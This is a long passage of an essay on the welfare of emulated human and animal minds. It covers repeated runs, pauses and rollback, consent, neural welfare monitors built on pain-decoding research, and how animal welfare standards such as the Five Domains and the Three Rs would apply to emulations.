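Kent asks whether repeated experiences add value. He imagines a terminally ill 21-year-old called Alice whose emulation will have a good life in a closed world. The emulation's makers can run exactly the same life many times, or emulate many different people once each. Kent uses "replication futility" for the view that repeating Alice's life adds no value. On a weaker view, "replication inferiority", the repeats are worth less than the same number of different lives.

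Kent does not settle on either, but he finds it hard to avoid thinking that creating a billion identical Alices would be less good than creating a billion different people. He would be grateful for an extra year of life, but hardly more grateful to hear that the same year would run again elsewhere. It also seems unfair to him to give every life to Alice and none to anyone else.

Someone could accept both Bostrom's Duplication and Kent's replication futility by holding that there are two experiences but that the second adds no value. Bostrom and Kent disagree most clearly over whether experiences can be counted. Both discuss dividing each wire of a computer lengthwise. Kent suggests that an intact computer could already be regarded as several computers running in parallel, which makes it hard to say how many experiences it produces. Bostrom answers that imagining a division changes nothing.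 In his view, a second mind appears only when someone insulates the halves from each other, because each half can then respond independently to different inputs. By this test the librarian's ten sessions are separate, since the researcher could have changed one without changing the others.

The value of repeats matters even if exact ones are rare. Kent argues that a tiny difference, such as a brief change in the shade of one point in Alice's vision, could hardly make a repeat much more valuable. If exact repeats of pain added no harm, a researcher could run a painful session a thousand times with trivial changes and claim that nearly all the harm came from the first.

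But Kent's reasons concern good lives and do not apply well to pain. A preference for variety may explain why a billion identical happy lives seem disappointing, but few people would think that monotony makes torture less bad. Each time the librarian goes through the session, she feels all of its pain, with no memory of earlier runs to make it easier. It is safest to count every painful run in full. This would hinder research little, because an exact repeat gives the same results, and researchers could record the first run thoroughly instead.

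### Why a pause can still do harm

No brain activity takes place during a pause, so the emulation cannot be bored, lonely or in pain. If a man is paused in the middle of a migraine, his suffering stops until someone restarts him, which gives his makers time to find a remedy.

Bostrom and Shulman compare the emulation of a scanned person to resuming consciousness after a coma. *Killed by bad philosophy* (Hayworth, 2010), an essay in favour of uploading, opens with a patient whose surgeons need an untested procedure to gain time to repair a swollen artery in the brain. Surgeons already do something similar in some heart operations, cooling patients until their brains show no electrical activity. Most of these patients wake with their memories intact, and people do not generally think that they died and were replaced.

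The harm of a pause comes from what happens outside while the emulation is stopped. Suppose an operator pauses an emulated woman for five years without asking her. She feels no gap, but when she resumes, her daughter has started school, her employer has replaced her and her father has died. A very slow emulation would miss as much, but it could receive a few messages. On the view that welfare is getting what one wants, the pause harmed her because she wanted to be there. If only feelings matter, it harmed her by causing her grief when she found out and by depriving her of good years with her family.

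Terry Wallis, an American injured in a crash in 1984, began speaking again in 2003. He thought Ronald Reagan was still president, and the baby daughter he remembered was 19. His case is not an exact parallel to a paused emulation, because he had been minimally conscious for much of that time and his memory remained poor. A healthy emulation would probably catch up with the news faster, but it would still have missed the years in which its daughter grew up.

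A paused emulation can also die without anyone deciding to end its life, for example if the company storing its files closes and nobody takes them over. In the talk that Gizmodo reported, Sandberg asked when people should "pull the plug" on an emulation with a bad life and whether they should store it indefinitely instead. Storage avoids an irreversible choice only if someone keeps the files readable, pays for the hardware and eventually restarts the emulation.

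### Undoing a trauma or a failed body

Suppose an emulated man tries a winged body for three months and comes to feel detached from everything he does. Giving him back his old body might not help right away, because his brain has partly adapted to the wings. Restoring his earlier state would bring back a brain and body that worked together. But he would also forget why he gave up the wings, and might ask for them again.

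An emulation may no longer want to be restored to an earlier state, even if she once asked for it. In a hypothetical case, a woman leaves instructions to restore her if anything terrible happens. Someone attacks her while she is out of contact, and nobody finds the instructions for three years. By then she has recovered, made close friends among other victims and come to value the person she is. Restoring her would remove some bad memories, but she would also lose those friendships.

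Parfit argues that people should give priority to the values they now hold, even if they expect to hold different ones later. On this view, the woman could reasonably prefer her old outlook when she wrote the instructions and her new one when she refuses. Her later self should decide, because she would lose three years.

Rollback also erases any adaptation since the checkpoint. If an operator reset a partly paralysed emulation every month, it would never get past the initial shock of its paralysis.

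Rollback is most dangerous when an abuser controls it. He could torment an emulated librarian every Friday and restore Thursday's checkpoint before anyone visited. She would remember none of this, so she would greet him cheerfully each week and have nothing to report. An inspector who examined only her present brain state would find no trace of the abuse. She could also never learn the warning signs and plan to leave, as people who live with a violent partner can.

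### Consent, records and saved states

The list of rights in Gizmodo's article would let emulations refuse copying and reprogramming, but it does not mention rollback. Rollback needs a separate rule because it can erase years of an emulation's life without changing its source code.

| Problem | Rule |
|---|---|
| Suffering that nobody remembers | Count every run towards limits on pain and working hours, including those the operator discards |
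| A later self that wants to continue | Ask the emulation that is running now, and respect its refusal |
| Hidden abuse | Send an outside body a record of each rollback that the operator cannot alter |
| A restored self that does not know what it lost | Tell it how long the gap was and who ordered the rollback |
| A rollback made by mistake | Keep the replaced state for a fixed period |
| A pause that never ends | Set a restart date, put aside money for it and name someone outside who can order it |

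Advance consent is reasonable for short gaps. The librarian could agree at 9 a.m. to lose nine separate hours, much as a patient agrees to a sedative that blocks memory. She should still be able to change her mind during any run. If she refuses to be reset at the end of the third run, the researcher should let it continue and cancel the rest. The later runs would start from the same state, so her refusal is good evidence that she would object in those too.

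Consent to greater risks is harder to settle. Live Science raises the case of an emulation that volunteers for a painful or lethal experiment because a backup will replace it. Current views on self-experimentation would forbid this, though Sandberg notes that ideas about acceptable risk have changed over time. The emulation may also change its mind while it is dying, so the experiment would at least need a way for it to stop the procedure.

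Bostrom and Shulman warn that informed consent alone does not reliably protect digital minds, because someone could engineer it or make many copies of an unusually compliant person. Rollback offers a simpler way to manipulate consent. An operator could ask an emulated librarian to accept a dangerous job, restore her checkpoint each time she refused, and try different wording until she agreed. She would then honestly report that he had asked only once. Records should therefore include every refusal, and an agreement should not count if a rollback has erased an earlier refusal.

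Before any rollback, an emulation should also be able to leave a message for its restored self, as Parfit did with his letter. The operator should not be able to read or delete it. The man with the wings could explain why he gave them up, and the librarian could describe what happened on Friday. The restored self might prefer not to read about a trauma, but should know that the message exists. An accurate outside clock would also help, since a missing day would show that something had happened.

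Some resets would serve a good purpose. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a digital inspector could search private computers, report any crime and then discard its memories of the search to protect the owners' privacy. The inspector would have to agree to this, and it might be glad to forget some of what it saw. But it could not notice a pattern across visits, so someone else would have to compare its reports.

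If an operator restores an emulation to an earlier state but saves the later one, the rollback is closer to a pause for the later self, because someone could restart it. Bostrom and Shulman propose preserving the states of early AI systems so that people can compensate them once it is safe, and people could do the same for an emulation that an operator had wrongly reset. But a thief could steal a saved state and restart it at a moment of great suffering. Whoever stores it should encrypt it and keep the key away from the operator.

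A saved state might hold the only witness to a crime. If the police restarted the librarian from Friday's saved state to ask what the abuser had done, they would be waking a frightened woman while another copy of her had gone on living since then. They should not do this unless they are prepared to let her go on living after she gives evidence.

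## Reading welfare from simulated neural activity

If an abuser resets the emulated librarian every Friday, she cannot remember the abuse to report it. A welfare monitor, a program that estimates how an emulation feels from its simulated neural activity, could detect her distress while it was happening. It could also help an emulation that cannot speak, such as a mouse, or one that is too afraid of its operators to complain.

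People might want a monitor to show whether an emulation is conscious at the moment, whether it is in pain, and whether its life is going well. One answer can be good when another is bad. For example, a marathon runner may be in pain on one of the best days of her life, and a lonely widower may be perfectly comfortable but have nothing he wants to live for.

### What complete access would change

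Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method can yet record every spike from more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. Measures of the human brain are much cruder. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects changes in blood oxygen, which lag behind neural activity by several seconds, and each point in the image covers tens of thousands of neurons or more. Electrodes inside the brain are faster and more precise, but they reach only a few places and require surgery.

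An emulation's neural activity is already in a computer's memory, so its operator could record every simulated neuron and find the same ones again the next day. Surgeons placing electrodes in a biological brain can't be sure of reaching the same spot twice. *Human intracranial signal stability tracks anatomical accuracy after electrode reimplantation* describes pain patients whose doctors tested 10 to 16 brain regions with temporary electrodes and later put permanent ones into the best sites. The new signals matched the old ones better when the surgeons had returned to the original spots more accurately.

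The operator could also rerun the same moment from a checkpoint with one change, such as silencing a group of neurons. Experimenters can't do this with a patient because a living brain never returns to exactly the same state.

Someone would still have to work out which activity matters for welfare. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard methods from neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor while it ran three old video games. They could record every transistor and disable any of them, but the methods did not reveal how the chip worked. Disabling certain transistors stopped Donkey Kong but not the other two games, and a careless researcher might have concluded that those transistors were specific to Donkey Kong.

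### Hidden awareness

If emulations can be conscious, monitoring their simulated neural activity might show whether one is conscious now or in something like dreamless sleep. It couldn't show that emulations can be conscious at all, because a faithful copy would have the same activity as the original brain whether or not it felt anything.

Doctors face a similar problem with patients who do not respond after a brain injury. In 2006 Adrian Owen and his colleagues asked a woman who seemed to be in a vegetative state to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her house. Her brain activity resembled that of healthy volunteers doing the same. In a study published in 2024, Yelena Bodien and her colleagues tested 241 patients who did not visibly follow commands. Scans with fMRI or recordings from electrodes on the scalp showed that 60 of them (25 per cent) followed instructions such as imagining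 a movement.

The team also tested 112 patients who did visibly follow commands, and only 38 per cent of them passed. Failing the test is therefore poor evidence that a patient is unconscious.

An operator could give a motionless emulation the same test by asking it to imagine squeezing its hand and then reading the activity in its motor areas. The test would not work on a mouse, or on a person too confused to understand. Another method, which needs no cooperation, is to send a magnetic pulse into the brain and measure how complex the electrical response is. In conscious people the response spreads and varies from one area to the next, while in dreamless sleep it stays local or looks much the same everywhere. In a 2016 study, this measure identified 36 of 38 patients who showed minimal but definite signs of consciousness. An operator could simulate the pulse, though a rule that works for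 human brains might not work for a mouse's.

### A brain signature for physical pain

Wager, Atlas and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain*, developed the best-known brain measure of pain in four studies of 114 healthy people. In the first, 20 people rated heat on their forearms, from pleasantly warm to very painful. A program gave a weight, w, to the activity, a, at each point in brain regions that earlier research had linked to pain. Adding up the weighted activity gives a single score:

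score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

The program calculated the weights that best predicted the ratings, and the researchers tested them on people whose data it had not used. The predictions were off by about one point on a nine-point scale. Using a threshold score to identify painful heat correctly classified 95 per cent of the painful cases (the sensitivity) and 95 per cent of the painless ones (the specificity). In a second study, with 33 new people and a different scanner, both figures were 93 per cent. In another study, an opioid painkiller lowered the score.

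The remaining study tested 40 people who still felt intensely rejected after a break-up. When they looked at a photograph of their former partner, 27 per cent of them scored as if they were in physical pain. Wager and colleagues rightly counted these as errors, because the score is meant to measure physical pain. But a welfare monitor that relied on this score would miss the other 73 per cent, who were also unhappy. *Brain Signature Predicts Negative Emotion in Individuals* (Weaver, 2015) describes a separate signature for the negative emotion that distressing photographs cause. A monitor would probably need several decoders, which are programs that estimate a feeling from brain activity.

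Later tests of the pain signature had mixed results. *Common and distinct neural representations of aversive somatic and visceral stimulation* applied it to four studies of pain or discomfort in the gullet, stomach and rectum. When the researchers compared two scans of the same person, the signature correctly identified the one taken during unpleasant stimulation 87 to 100 per cent of the time. According to *The neurologic pain signature responds to nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory treatment vs placebo*, the signature also responds to pain from an arthritic knee, and its response falls when patients take naproxen. But patients who reported more pain than others did not have higher scores, so the signature seems better for tracking changes in one person's pain than for comparing pain between people.

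The neurologic pain signature also responds to things that don't hurt. In *Investigating the specificity of the neurologic pain signature*, 40 people became breathless in a scanner and, separately, did a finger-opposition task, touching the thumb to the fingertips. The signature responded to both, and more strongly to the finger task. Either response may have been smaller than the response to painful heat.

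The signature can also miss changes in how much something hurts. In *Placebo treatment affects brain systems related to affective and cognitive processes*, a study of 392 people, a placebo reduced reported pain but not signature scores. *Distinct Brain Systems Mediate the Effects of Nociceptive Input and Self-Regulation* found that people could make heat hurt more or less by thinking about it differently, with no matching change in the signature. *A distributed brain response predicting the facial expression of acute nociceptive pain* found that existing signatures could not predict how much people grimaced.

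The signature therefore seems to measure mainly how the brain processes signals from the body, and less how the person interprets them. If an emulated man came to suffer less from a toothache by thinking about it differently, his score might still stay high.

### Chronic pain and implanted electrodes

Brief heat on a healthy arm is a poor model of pain that lasts for years. Shirvalkar, Prosky and colleagues (2023), in *First-in-human prediction of chronic pain state using intracranial neural biomarkers*, implanted electrodes in four people with severe nerve pain. The electrodes recorded from the anterior cingulate cortex and the orbitofrontal cortex, two areas at the front of the brain. For three to six months, participants rated their pain several times a day during their normal lives and recorded their brain activity with each rating.

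The team fitted a separate decoder for each person to classify pain ratings as above or below that person's median. Sensitivity ranged from 62 to 84 per cent and specificity from 56 to 82 per cent. The decoders were poor at predicting exact ratings. Average pain was 7.8 out of 10, so many of the days rated "low" would still be bad days for most people. The study shows that a decoder can distinguish worse pain from milder pain, but data from people with no painless days can't show what relief would look like.

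A decoder trained on chronic pain also worked for brief heat pain in only one of the four people. The most informative signals also differed from person to person. An emulation might therefore need its own decoder, and that decoder might fail on a kind of pain it was not trained on.

A follow-up, *Personalized, closed-loop deep brain stimulation for chronic pain* (2025), used such decoders for treatment. Doctors first tested several brain sites in six patients, then implanted permanent devices in the five who got worthwhile relief. The devices stimulated the brain in response to the decoded pain signal and worked better than sham stimulation in a double-blind trial. The trial is weaker evidence for the decoders than for the treatment, because stimulation at other times might have helped too.

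Liu, Quigg and colleagues studied six other patients with electrodes in the insula, a fold of cortex involved in pain (*Stable insular spectral patterns underlie dynamic pain encoding in chronic neuropathic pain*, August 2026). Over 34 days of recordings in total, one brain rhythm was linked most closely to how intense the pain was and another to how unpleasant it was. The first link accounted for about 33 per cent of the day-to-day variation within a person, and the second for about 19 per cent. Liu and colleagues call the results exploratory. If they hold up, a monitor should measure intensity and unpleasantness separately, because a pain can be strong without bothering someone much.

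### Liking, wanting and a life that goes well

Reading pleasure from neural activity needs similar care. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Morten Kringelbach distinguish liking, the pleasure of having something, from wanting, the motivation to get it. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar, much as human babies do. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine stop seeking food and will starve unless someone feeds them, but they still lick their lips at sugar. Extra dopamine makes rats work harder for sugar without increasing lip-licking, whereas stimulating opioid receptors in certain small brain areas does increase it.

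Lip-licking is only indirect evidence of pleasure, but a similar split between wanting something and enjoying it seems to occur in people. In the early 1970s, a patient with an electrode in his brain pressed the button that activated it up to 1,500 times in a three-hour session. Berridge and Kringelbach point out that he never clearly said it felt good.

A monitor that treated dopamine activity as happiness could give a high score to an emulated worker who was obsessed with a job he didn't enjoy. His employer might have an incentive to accept that score.

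Mood is more closely tied to how a life is going. *Closed-loop neuromodulation* describes only one patient, whose severe depression rose and fell with activity in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion. A device that stimulated another region whenever this activity appeared brought the patient a quick and lasting remission.

Even a perfect mood reading could establish how well a life is going only if welfare consists of good feelings. An emulated man whose letters from his sister are actually written by a program has the same neural activity as he would if she had written the same words. If he is badly off because he has lost touch with her, someone would have to check who writes the letters to find out, since his neural activity would be the same either way.

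### Metzinger's conditions for suffering

Metzinger (2016), in *Suffering*, proposes four conditions that a being must meet in order to suffer:

- It is conscious.
- It has a conscious model of itself, so that a bad state feels like its own.
- The state has negative valence, meaning that it feels bad and the being wants it to end.
- The state is transparent, meaning that the being cannot experience it as a mere representation in its mind. A man may know that his toothache is activity in his brain, but he still feels it as a plain fact about his tooth.

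Metzinger argues that people should give moral consideration to anything that meets all four conditions because, as far as anyone knows, they could be enough for suffering. He does not claim that they are enough.

An awake emulated adult would normally meet the conditions of consciousness and having a self-model. A monitor should therefore concentrate on whether the emulation wants its present state to end and whether it can distance itself from that state. Metzinger describes pain as fixing a person's attention on the painful part, and he treats loss of control as a mark of suffering in general. A monitor could measure how soon the emulation's attention returns to the pain after a distraction. A monitor that measured only intensity would not distinguish a runner with burning legs, who can stop whenever she likes, from an emulation that feels the same burning in legs it cannot move.

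The self-model condition is the most doubtful. An emulated mouse, or a human emulation made from a badly flawed scan, might have only a faint sense of self and still suffer intensely. Metzinger would extend protection to any system with even a rudimentary self-model, but a monitor might fail to detect one. The monitor would be safer if it raised the alarm at strong negative valence without waiting for proof of a self-model.

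Metzinger also suggests a unit of suffering, the "negative self-model moment", and wants to reduce how often such moments occur. A simple count would treat a minute of mild embarrassment like a minute of agony, so the monitor would need to weight each moment by how bad it was. Nobody knows how long one moment lasts in the brain.

In a pilot study, Metzinger's group sent philosophy students ten text messages a day for a week and asked whether, after death, they would want to relive for ever the moment just before each message. On average, the students chose 31 per cent of the moments. In a second study that left out the afterlife, the figure was about 28 per cent. The groups were small and unrepresentative, and some students objected that most moments are neutral. They had a point, since someone might not want to relive a dull bus journey even if it wasn't bad. A monitor that used this standard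 would flag most human lives as bad.

### Building a monitor

Metzinger's random prompts would be a good way to start collecting data for a monitor. Suppose a team wants to monitor an emulated man who often has migraines. A program asks him at random times how strong any pain is, how much it bothers him and whether he wants it to stop. It stores each answer with a record of his neural activity just beforehand. The times are random because he might otherwise report only his worst attacks. The team should not cause pain to collect examples, since his migraines already provide enough.

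The team then fits a decoder that predicts his answers from his activity. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and the man may give only a few hundred answers, so an enormous number of decoders would fit those answers by chance. Wager and colleagues reduced a smaller version of this problem by limiting their decoder to certain brain regions and using a method that discouraged unnecessary weights.

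Next, the team tests the decoder on answers it was not trained on. The team should hold back whole weeks, because two moments in the same afternoon are so alike that a decoder could do well just by identifying the afternoon. Shirvalkar and colleagues trained decoders on the first 70 per cent of each person's recordings and tested them on the rest, and the decoders worked well for three of the four people. The team should also hold back whole kinds of pain, such as toothache, to see whether the decoder can detect a kind it was not trained on.

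So far the decoder has only found activity that correlates with pain. To test whether that activity helps cause the pain, the team saves a checkpoint during a migraine and runs two versions of the next minute, one as normal and one with the activity suppressed. If the man in the second version says the pain has gone, takes his hand from his forehead and turns the lights back on, the activity probably does help cause it. If he says he is fine but still lies in the dark holding his head, the team may have changed only what he says. The team should repeat the comparison in case the two runs differ by chance, but only a few times, because the pain in each run matters morally.

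Decoding is also easier when comparing two runs. Wager and colleagues used the signature to identify the more painful of two scans from the same person, one involving painful heat and the other a break-up. It was right 95 per cent of the time, much better than with a fixed threshold. The comparison shows only which run is worse, though, and both could be painful.

### How many alarms would be false

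A monitor with good test results can still raise mostly false alarms if pain is rare. Let b be the base rate, the share of checks made while the emulation is in pain. Let s be the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate, which is 1 minus the specificity. Then:

share of alarms that are false = (1 − b)f ÷ [(1 − b)f + bs]

Suppose the monitor checks an emulation 10,000 times and it is in pain for 100 of them, a base rate of 1 per cent.

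| Monitor | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% sensitivity, 5% false-alarm rate (painful heat against warmth) | 95 | 495 | 84% |
| 85% sensitivity, 27% false-alarm rate (painful heat against a photo of a former partner) | 85 | 2,673 | 97% |
| 99% sensitivity, 0.1% false-alarm rate (an imagined future monitor) | 99 | 10 | 9% |

The first two rows use results from Wager and colleagues, whose tests contained roughly equal numbers of painful and painless cases. With equal numbers, only 5 per cent of the alarms in the first row would be false. The same monitor could be useful for one emulation and useless for another because their base rates of pain differ. If the man with migraines is in pain at a third of his checks, about 61 per cent of the alarms would be correct even with the monitor in the second row.

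Frequent checks make the problem worse. At one check per subjective second, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent produces about 86 false alarms per subjective day. At 1,000 times normal speed, they would all arrive within a minute and a half, too fast for a human inspector to investigate.

The operator could wait for several alarms in a row, which would remove many random false alarms but not errors with a lasting cause. For example, if finger movements raise the score, an emulated pianist might set off the alarm for as long as she played. Asking her whether anything hurts would usually be better.

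The monitor in the second row also misses 15 of the 100 painful checks, so the absence of an alert should never outweigh a complaint.

### Flawed reports and unfamiliar minds

A decoder trained on an emulation's reports of how it feels will reproduce the mistakes in those reports. If an emulation says it is comfortable whenever its operator is listening, the decoder will learn to classify hidden distress as comfort. More data of the same kind would not help, because it would contain the same mistake. The team could have an independent interviewer collect some of the reports and check them against behaviour, such as whether the emulation gives up something it values to have a supposedly harmless procedure stopped.

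Some minds cannot report what they feel. *Potential applications of artificial intelligence in pain management* points out that without such reports, researchers have no standard for training or testing a decoder. *Inferring pain experience in infants using quantitative whole-brain functional MRI signatures* applied adult signatures to babies, whose brains respond to painful stimuli in broadly similar areas to adults' but differ in several regions, and who cannot say whether the results are right. Reading pain in an emulated mouse would be harder still, though an operator could at least see whether it chose to switch on a virtual painkiller.

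Critics can also object that activity in a brain region never proves that someone has a particular feeling, since most regions have several functions. This is a good reason to distrust a monitor that measures only the insula. There is better support for a monitor that reads a detailed pattern and has passed the test of suppressing that pattern. *Whole Brain Emulation as an Anchor for AI Welfare* argues that whatever makes an emulation's states feel good or bad must lie in its computation. If so, the right pattern exists somewhere in the model, but the argument provides no way to recognise it.

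A decoder trained on healthy brains may be unable to measure welfare in a badly made emulation. If a scanning error makes a woman's neurons fire twice as fast as they should, the decoder will still produce a welfare score, but the score may be meaningless. The monitor should therefore measure how far her activity lies from anything in the training data and flag the score as unreliable when the gap is large. Her makers should treat that flag as a warning, because the emulations least like healthy people may be the most likely to be suffering.

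Even a healthy emulation's attitude to pain may drift from the original person's. A commenter on *Whole Brain Emulation as an Anchor for AI Welfare* expects this because the emulation would know that its pain protects nothing. A stubbed toe might come to feel insulting as well as sore. The team would therefore need to keep collecting reports and refitting the decoder.

### Changing the score instead of the life

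Once operators have to keep an emulation's welfare score high, they may find it easiest to alter the score itself. They could silence the neurons that the monitor reads and leave the emulation in pain. They might also reward the emulation for calm readings until it learned to produce them. Such training is quite possible, since a completely locked-in man learned to spell out messages by controlling the firing of a few of his own neurons.

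Outside inspectors could make cheating harder by using a second decoder that the operator has never seen and by checking the record of changes to the brain model. They could also repeat the suppression test, because a decoder that no longer tracks pain will also stop predicting what the emulation says or does.

Sometimes the operator will have changed the feeling itself. If an emulation were kept alone in a white room, its loneliness could be edited away, and a monitor would then correctly show that it felt fine, although it still had no friends. Inspectors should therefore check an emulation's living conditions as well as its monitor readings.

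### The privacy of neural data

A monitor that could read pain could probably be adapted to read attraction, boredom or contempt for an employer. An observer could tell which visitors the librarian dreaded even from a single distress score recorded every second. People who know that someone is reading their feelings may also try not to have certain feelings, which would be miserable.

Some governments have begun to protect brain data. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity, and two years later its Supreme Court ordered a company to delete data its headset had collected from a former senator. Colorado added neural data to its privacy law in 2024. Such laws mostly deal with companies that collect brain data through a device. The operator of an emulation must hold all of the emulation's brain data to run it, so a law protecting emulations would have to limit what the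 operator may compute from that data.

The monitor could be fairly discreet, running on sealed hardware, keeping no recordings and sending an outside body nothing except an alarm. That would make errors harder to investigate, so the emulation could be allowed to release more detail when it wants one investigated. An emulated adult who can speak for herself should normally be able to refuse monitoring. But the librarian's abuser could force her to refuse it every Friday, so any request to turn the monitor off should go to someone outside who can first talk to her alone.

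## Writing welfare standards for emulations

A welfare monitor's alarm is of little use unless someone has already decided how the operator must respond. No government has written such rules for emulations, but governments have been writing them since the 1960s for farm and laboratory animals, which also depend on their keepers for nearly everything.

### From the Brambell report to the Five Freedoms

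Ruth Harrison's book *Animal Machines* (1964) shocked British readers with its account of calves and hens that could hardly move. The government asked a committee under the zoologist Rogers Brambell to investigate. In 1965 the committee recommended that farm animals should at least have room to stand up, lie down, turn round, groom themselves and stretch their limbs. A 1968 Act made it an offence to cause livestock unnecessary pain or distress, and state vets visited farms to check on the animals, as a minister explained in UK Parliament's *Animal Welfare* (1986).

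A pig with room to turn round can still be hungry, ill or frightened. Webster (2016), in *Animal Welfare*, recalls that when he joined the government's advisory committee in 1979 he thought Brambell's list left out most welfare problems, so he proposed a broader one. The committee's successor published the final version in 1993. The Farm Animal Welfare Council's *Report on the Welfare of Laying Hens* (1997) pairs each of the Five Freedoms with a way to provide it:

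- freedom from hunger and thirst, through fresh water and a healthy diet
- freedom from discomfort, through shelter and a comfortable place to rest
- freedom from pain, injury and disease, through prevention or quick treatment
- freedom to behave normally, through enough space, proper facilities and the company of the animal's own kind
- freedom from fear and distress, through conditions and treatment that avoid mental suffering

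The council described these as "ideal states", not as standards that a farm had to meet.

### Why Mellor moved to the Five Domains

David Mellor, an animal welfare scientist in New Zealand, explains in *Updating Animal Welfare Thinking* (2016) that the freedoms originally meant "as free as possible from" hunger, pain and so on. Most later versions dropped this qualification, and some campaigners came to treat the freedoms as rights that a keeper could deliver in full. Mellor argues that no keeper could, and that a keeper can only keep feelings such as thirst and breathlessness mild. Thirst makes an animal drink and breathlessness makes it breathe harder, so an animal that never felt either would die.

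He also argues that removing bad feelings does not create good ones. A dog that is healthy, fed and free of pain may still have nothing to enjoy if it lives alone in a bare kennel. It needs chances to explore, play and be with others, though a dog in severe pain will make little use of them.

The argument about thirst is weaker for emulations. A simulated man would not starve if an operator held his appetite signals at the level they reach after a good meal, so he could come much closer to complete freedom from hunger than any animal. But the argument about good feelings applies to him in full. He might miss looking forward to dinner, and he could be free of hunger, pain and nausea in an empty room and still have a poor life.

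Mellor's alternative is the Five Domains, which he and a colleague devised in 1994 for research animals. New Zealand has required its animal ethics committees to use them since 1997. *The 2020 Five Domains Model* (Mellor, Beausoleil and colleagues, 2020) lists the domains as nutrition, physical environment, health, behavioural interactions and mental state. Assessors use evidence from the first four to judge the animal's probable mental state. Behavioural interactions cover how an animal deals with its surroundings, other animals and people, and especially whether it can pursue its own goals. For example, a tired racehorse feels pain when the jockey whips it, and may also feel helpless because it cannot get away.

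Webster thinks the domains are useful to scientists but too elaborate for everyone else. He compares making such long lists to inflating the Ten Commandments into the Book of Leviticus. But he accepts that his freedoms neglected good experiences and described only a moment in an animal's life. He would now replace the freedom to behave normally with "Freedom of Choice".

### How assessors grade the domains

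Mellor and colleagues grade harms from A (none) to E (very severe), depending on how intense a bad feeling is and how long it lasts. They grade benefits from 0 to +++. An opportunity counts only if the animal takes it, and a hazard counts only if there is evidence that it is causing harm. Suppose an assessor visits the emulated librarian after her first month. A hum in her flat bothers her for most of the day, so the assessor grades it C. She gardens every morning and talks about it with pleasure, so gardening gets ++. The virtual town has a swimming pool, but she has never used it, so it gets 0.

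The assessor would not add the grades together. Mellor and colleagues say nobody can determine how much one feeling matters relative to another, so they offer no overall score for quality of life. They also reject numerical grades, which would suggest more precision than these judgements have.

Many people who use the domains give numbers anyway. Hampton, Hemsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the utility of the Five Domains model*, cite a score of 4D for shooting wild camels in the chest, where 4 (out of 5) is the rating for suffering before death and D is the rating for the manner of death. They knew of no study that had tested whether a second panel would give the same scores, and few studies explained how the organisers had chosen their panel. Some panels graded written procedures without checking what staff actually did. At worst, a score might reflect only the opinion of the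 panel's most vocal member. Hampton and colleagues count some of their own earlier papers as examples of misuse, but they still recommend the domains as a way to think about welfare.

Some of these faults would be easier to correct with emulations, because two panels could examine a recording of the same week and compare their grades. But at first neither panel would include anyone who had lived as an emulation.

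More seriously, a total score could let a pleasant garden make up for untreated pain. Webster doubts that affectionate company can offset a cow's chronic lameness, and says keepers should treat the lameness. A standard for emulations should therefore set a separate minimum for each condition.

### The Three Rs

Researchers who experiment on animals follow the Three Rs, which William Russell and Rex Burch proposed in 1959. Bostrom (2018), in *The Interests of Digital Minds*, describes them as replacement (avoid using animals where possible), reduction (use fewer) and refinement (cause less suffering and give the animals better lives). In Britain, animal experiments need licences for the project, the people and the place, and every application requires weighing harms against benefits. Bostrom suggests that something like the Three Rs should guide research on some digital minds, but warns that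 rules suited to animals may not suit these minds.

Emulated animals are a form of replacement, since an emulated mouse could take the place of a living one. But in a talk that Gizmodo reported, Sandberg pointed out that building accurate virtual animals will probably require experiments on real ones. Researchers would then have to apply the principle of replacement again, to the emulation. If they only want to know how a drug affects the heart, they can simulate a mouse's heart without its brain.

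To measure reduction, laboratories should report every run and the subjective hours in each, because a laboratory that scanned one mouse and ran it a thousand times could otherwise claim to have used a single animal. Researchers need fewer runs to detect an effect if they start them from the same checkpoint, because the runs then differ only in what the researchers change. But a thousand runs of one mouse show only how that mouse responds, and other mice might respond differently.

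Sandberg told Live Science that researchers might refine experiments on emulated animals by giving the animals virtual painkillers or leaving out their pain systems. Neither would help in a study of pain itself. In *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015), he suggests that an experiment too painful for a living animal may also be too painful for its emulation.

### Translating the domains

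| Domain | For an animal | For an emulation | Possible harm | Possible benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrition | Food and water | Simulated metabolic signals and secure computing resources | Constant hunger, or a host that runs out of money | An appetite and a good meal |
| Physical environment | Housing, air, light and bedding | The virtual world | A hum it cannot switch off | Sunshine and changing weather |
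| Health | Injury, disease and fitness | Stable, error-free running | A fault that sets off pain fibres | Feeling rested and strong |
| Behavioural interactions | Surroundings, other animals and people | Agency and company | Doors that only the operator can open | Friends and useful work |
| Mental state | Feelings that an assessor infers from the other domains | Feelings that an assessor judges from reports and monitoring | Distress it is afraid to mention | Enjoyment that shows in what it chooses to do |

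Animal welfare standards for nutrition translate least well to emulations, because food both prevents hunger and keeps an animal alive. An emulation's hunger depends on its simulated appetite signals, while electricity keeps it running. Faulty signals could make it very hungry on a computer with plenty of power, and a power cut would stop it without it feeling anything. Welfare checks therefore have to cover the appetite signals and the power supply separately.

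The rule that an opportunity counts only if someone uses it also suits people poorly, because they can value opportunities they never use. The librarian may never call her former employer, but she would mind if the operator blocked the number.

### What has no animal counterpart

Animal welfare codes don't cover speed or rollback, because a farmer can't speed up a cow's experience or return the cow to an earlier state. An operator could therefore comply fully with such a code while running an emulation alone at k = 1,000 for an entire weekend.

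Copying makes it unclear whom a standard covers. An assessor who visits the librarian in her pleasant flat learns nothing about a copy of her on another machine. Hampton and colleagues describe a similar gap in studies of pest control, where researchers may grade the suffering of poisoned rats but ignore the other animals the poison kills. An assessor of emulations should start by asking for a list of every run and every stored state.

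Welfare standards for emulations also have to cover computer security, because good treatment by the operator does not protect an emulation from intruders. A thief can copy an emulation without removing the original or making it feel anything, so the theft is harder to notice than the theft of an animal. Sandberg, whom Chomanski quotes, describes illicit copying as an undetectable violation, and notes that anyone with access to the computer could erase or change the emulation's mental states.

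### Why a human emulation needs more than an animal code

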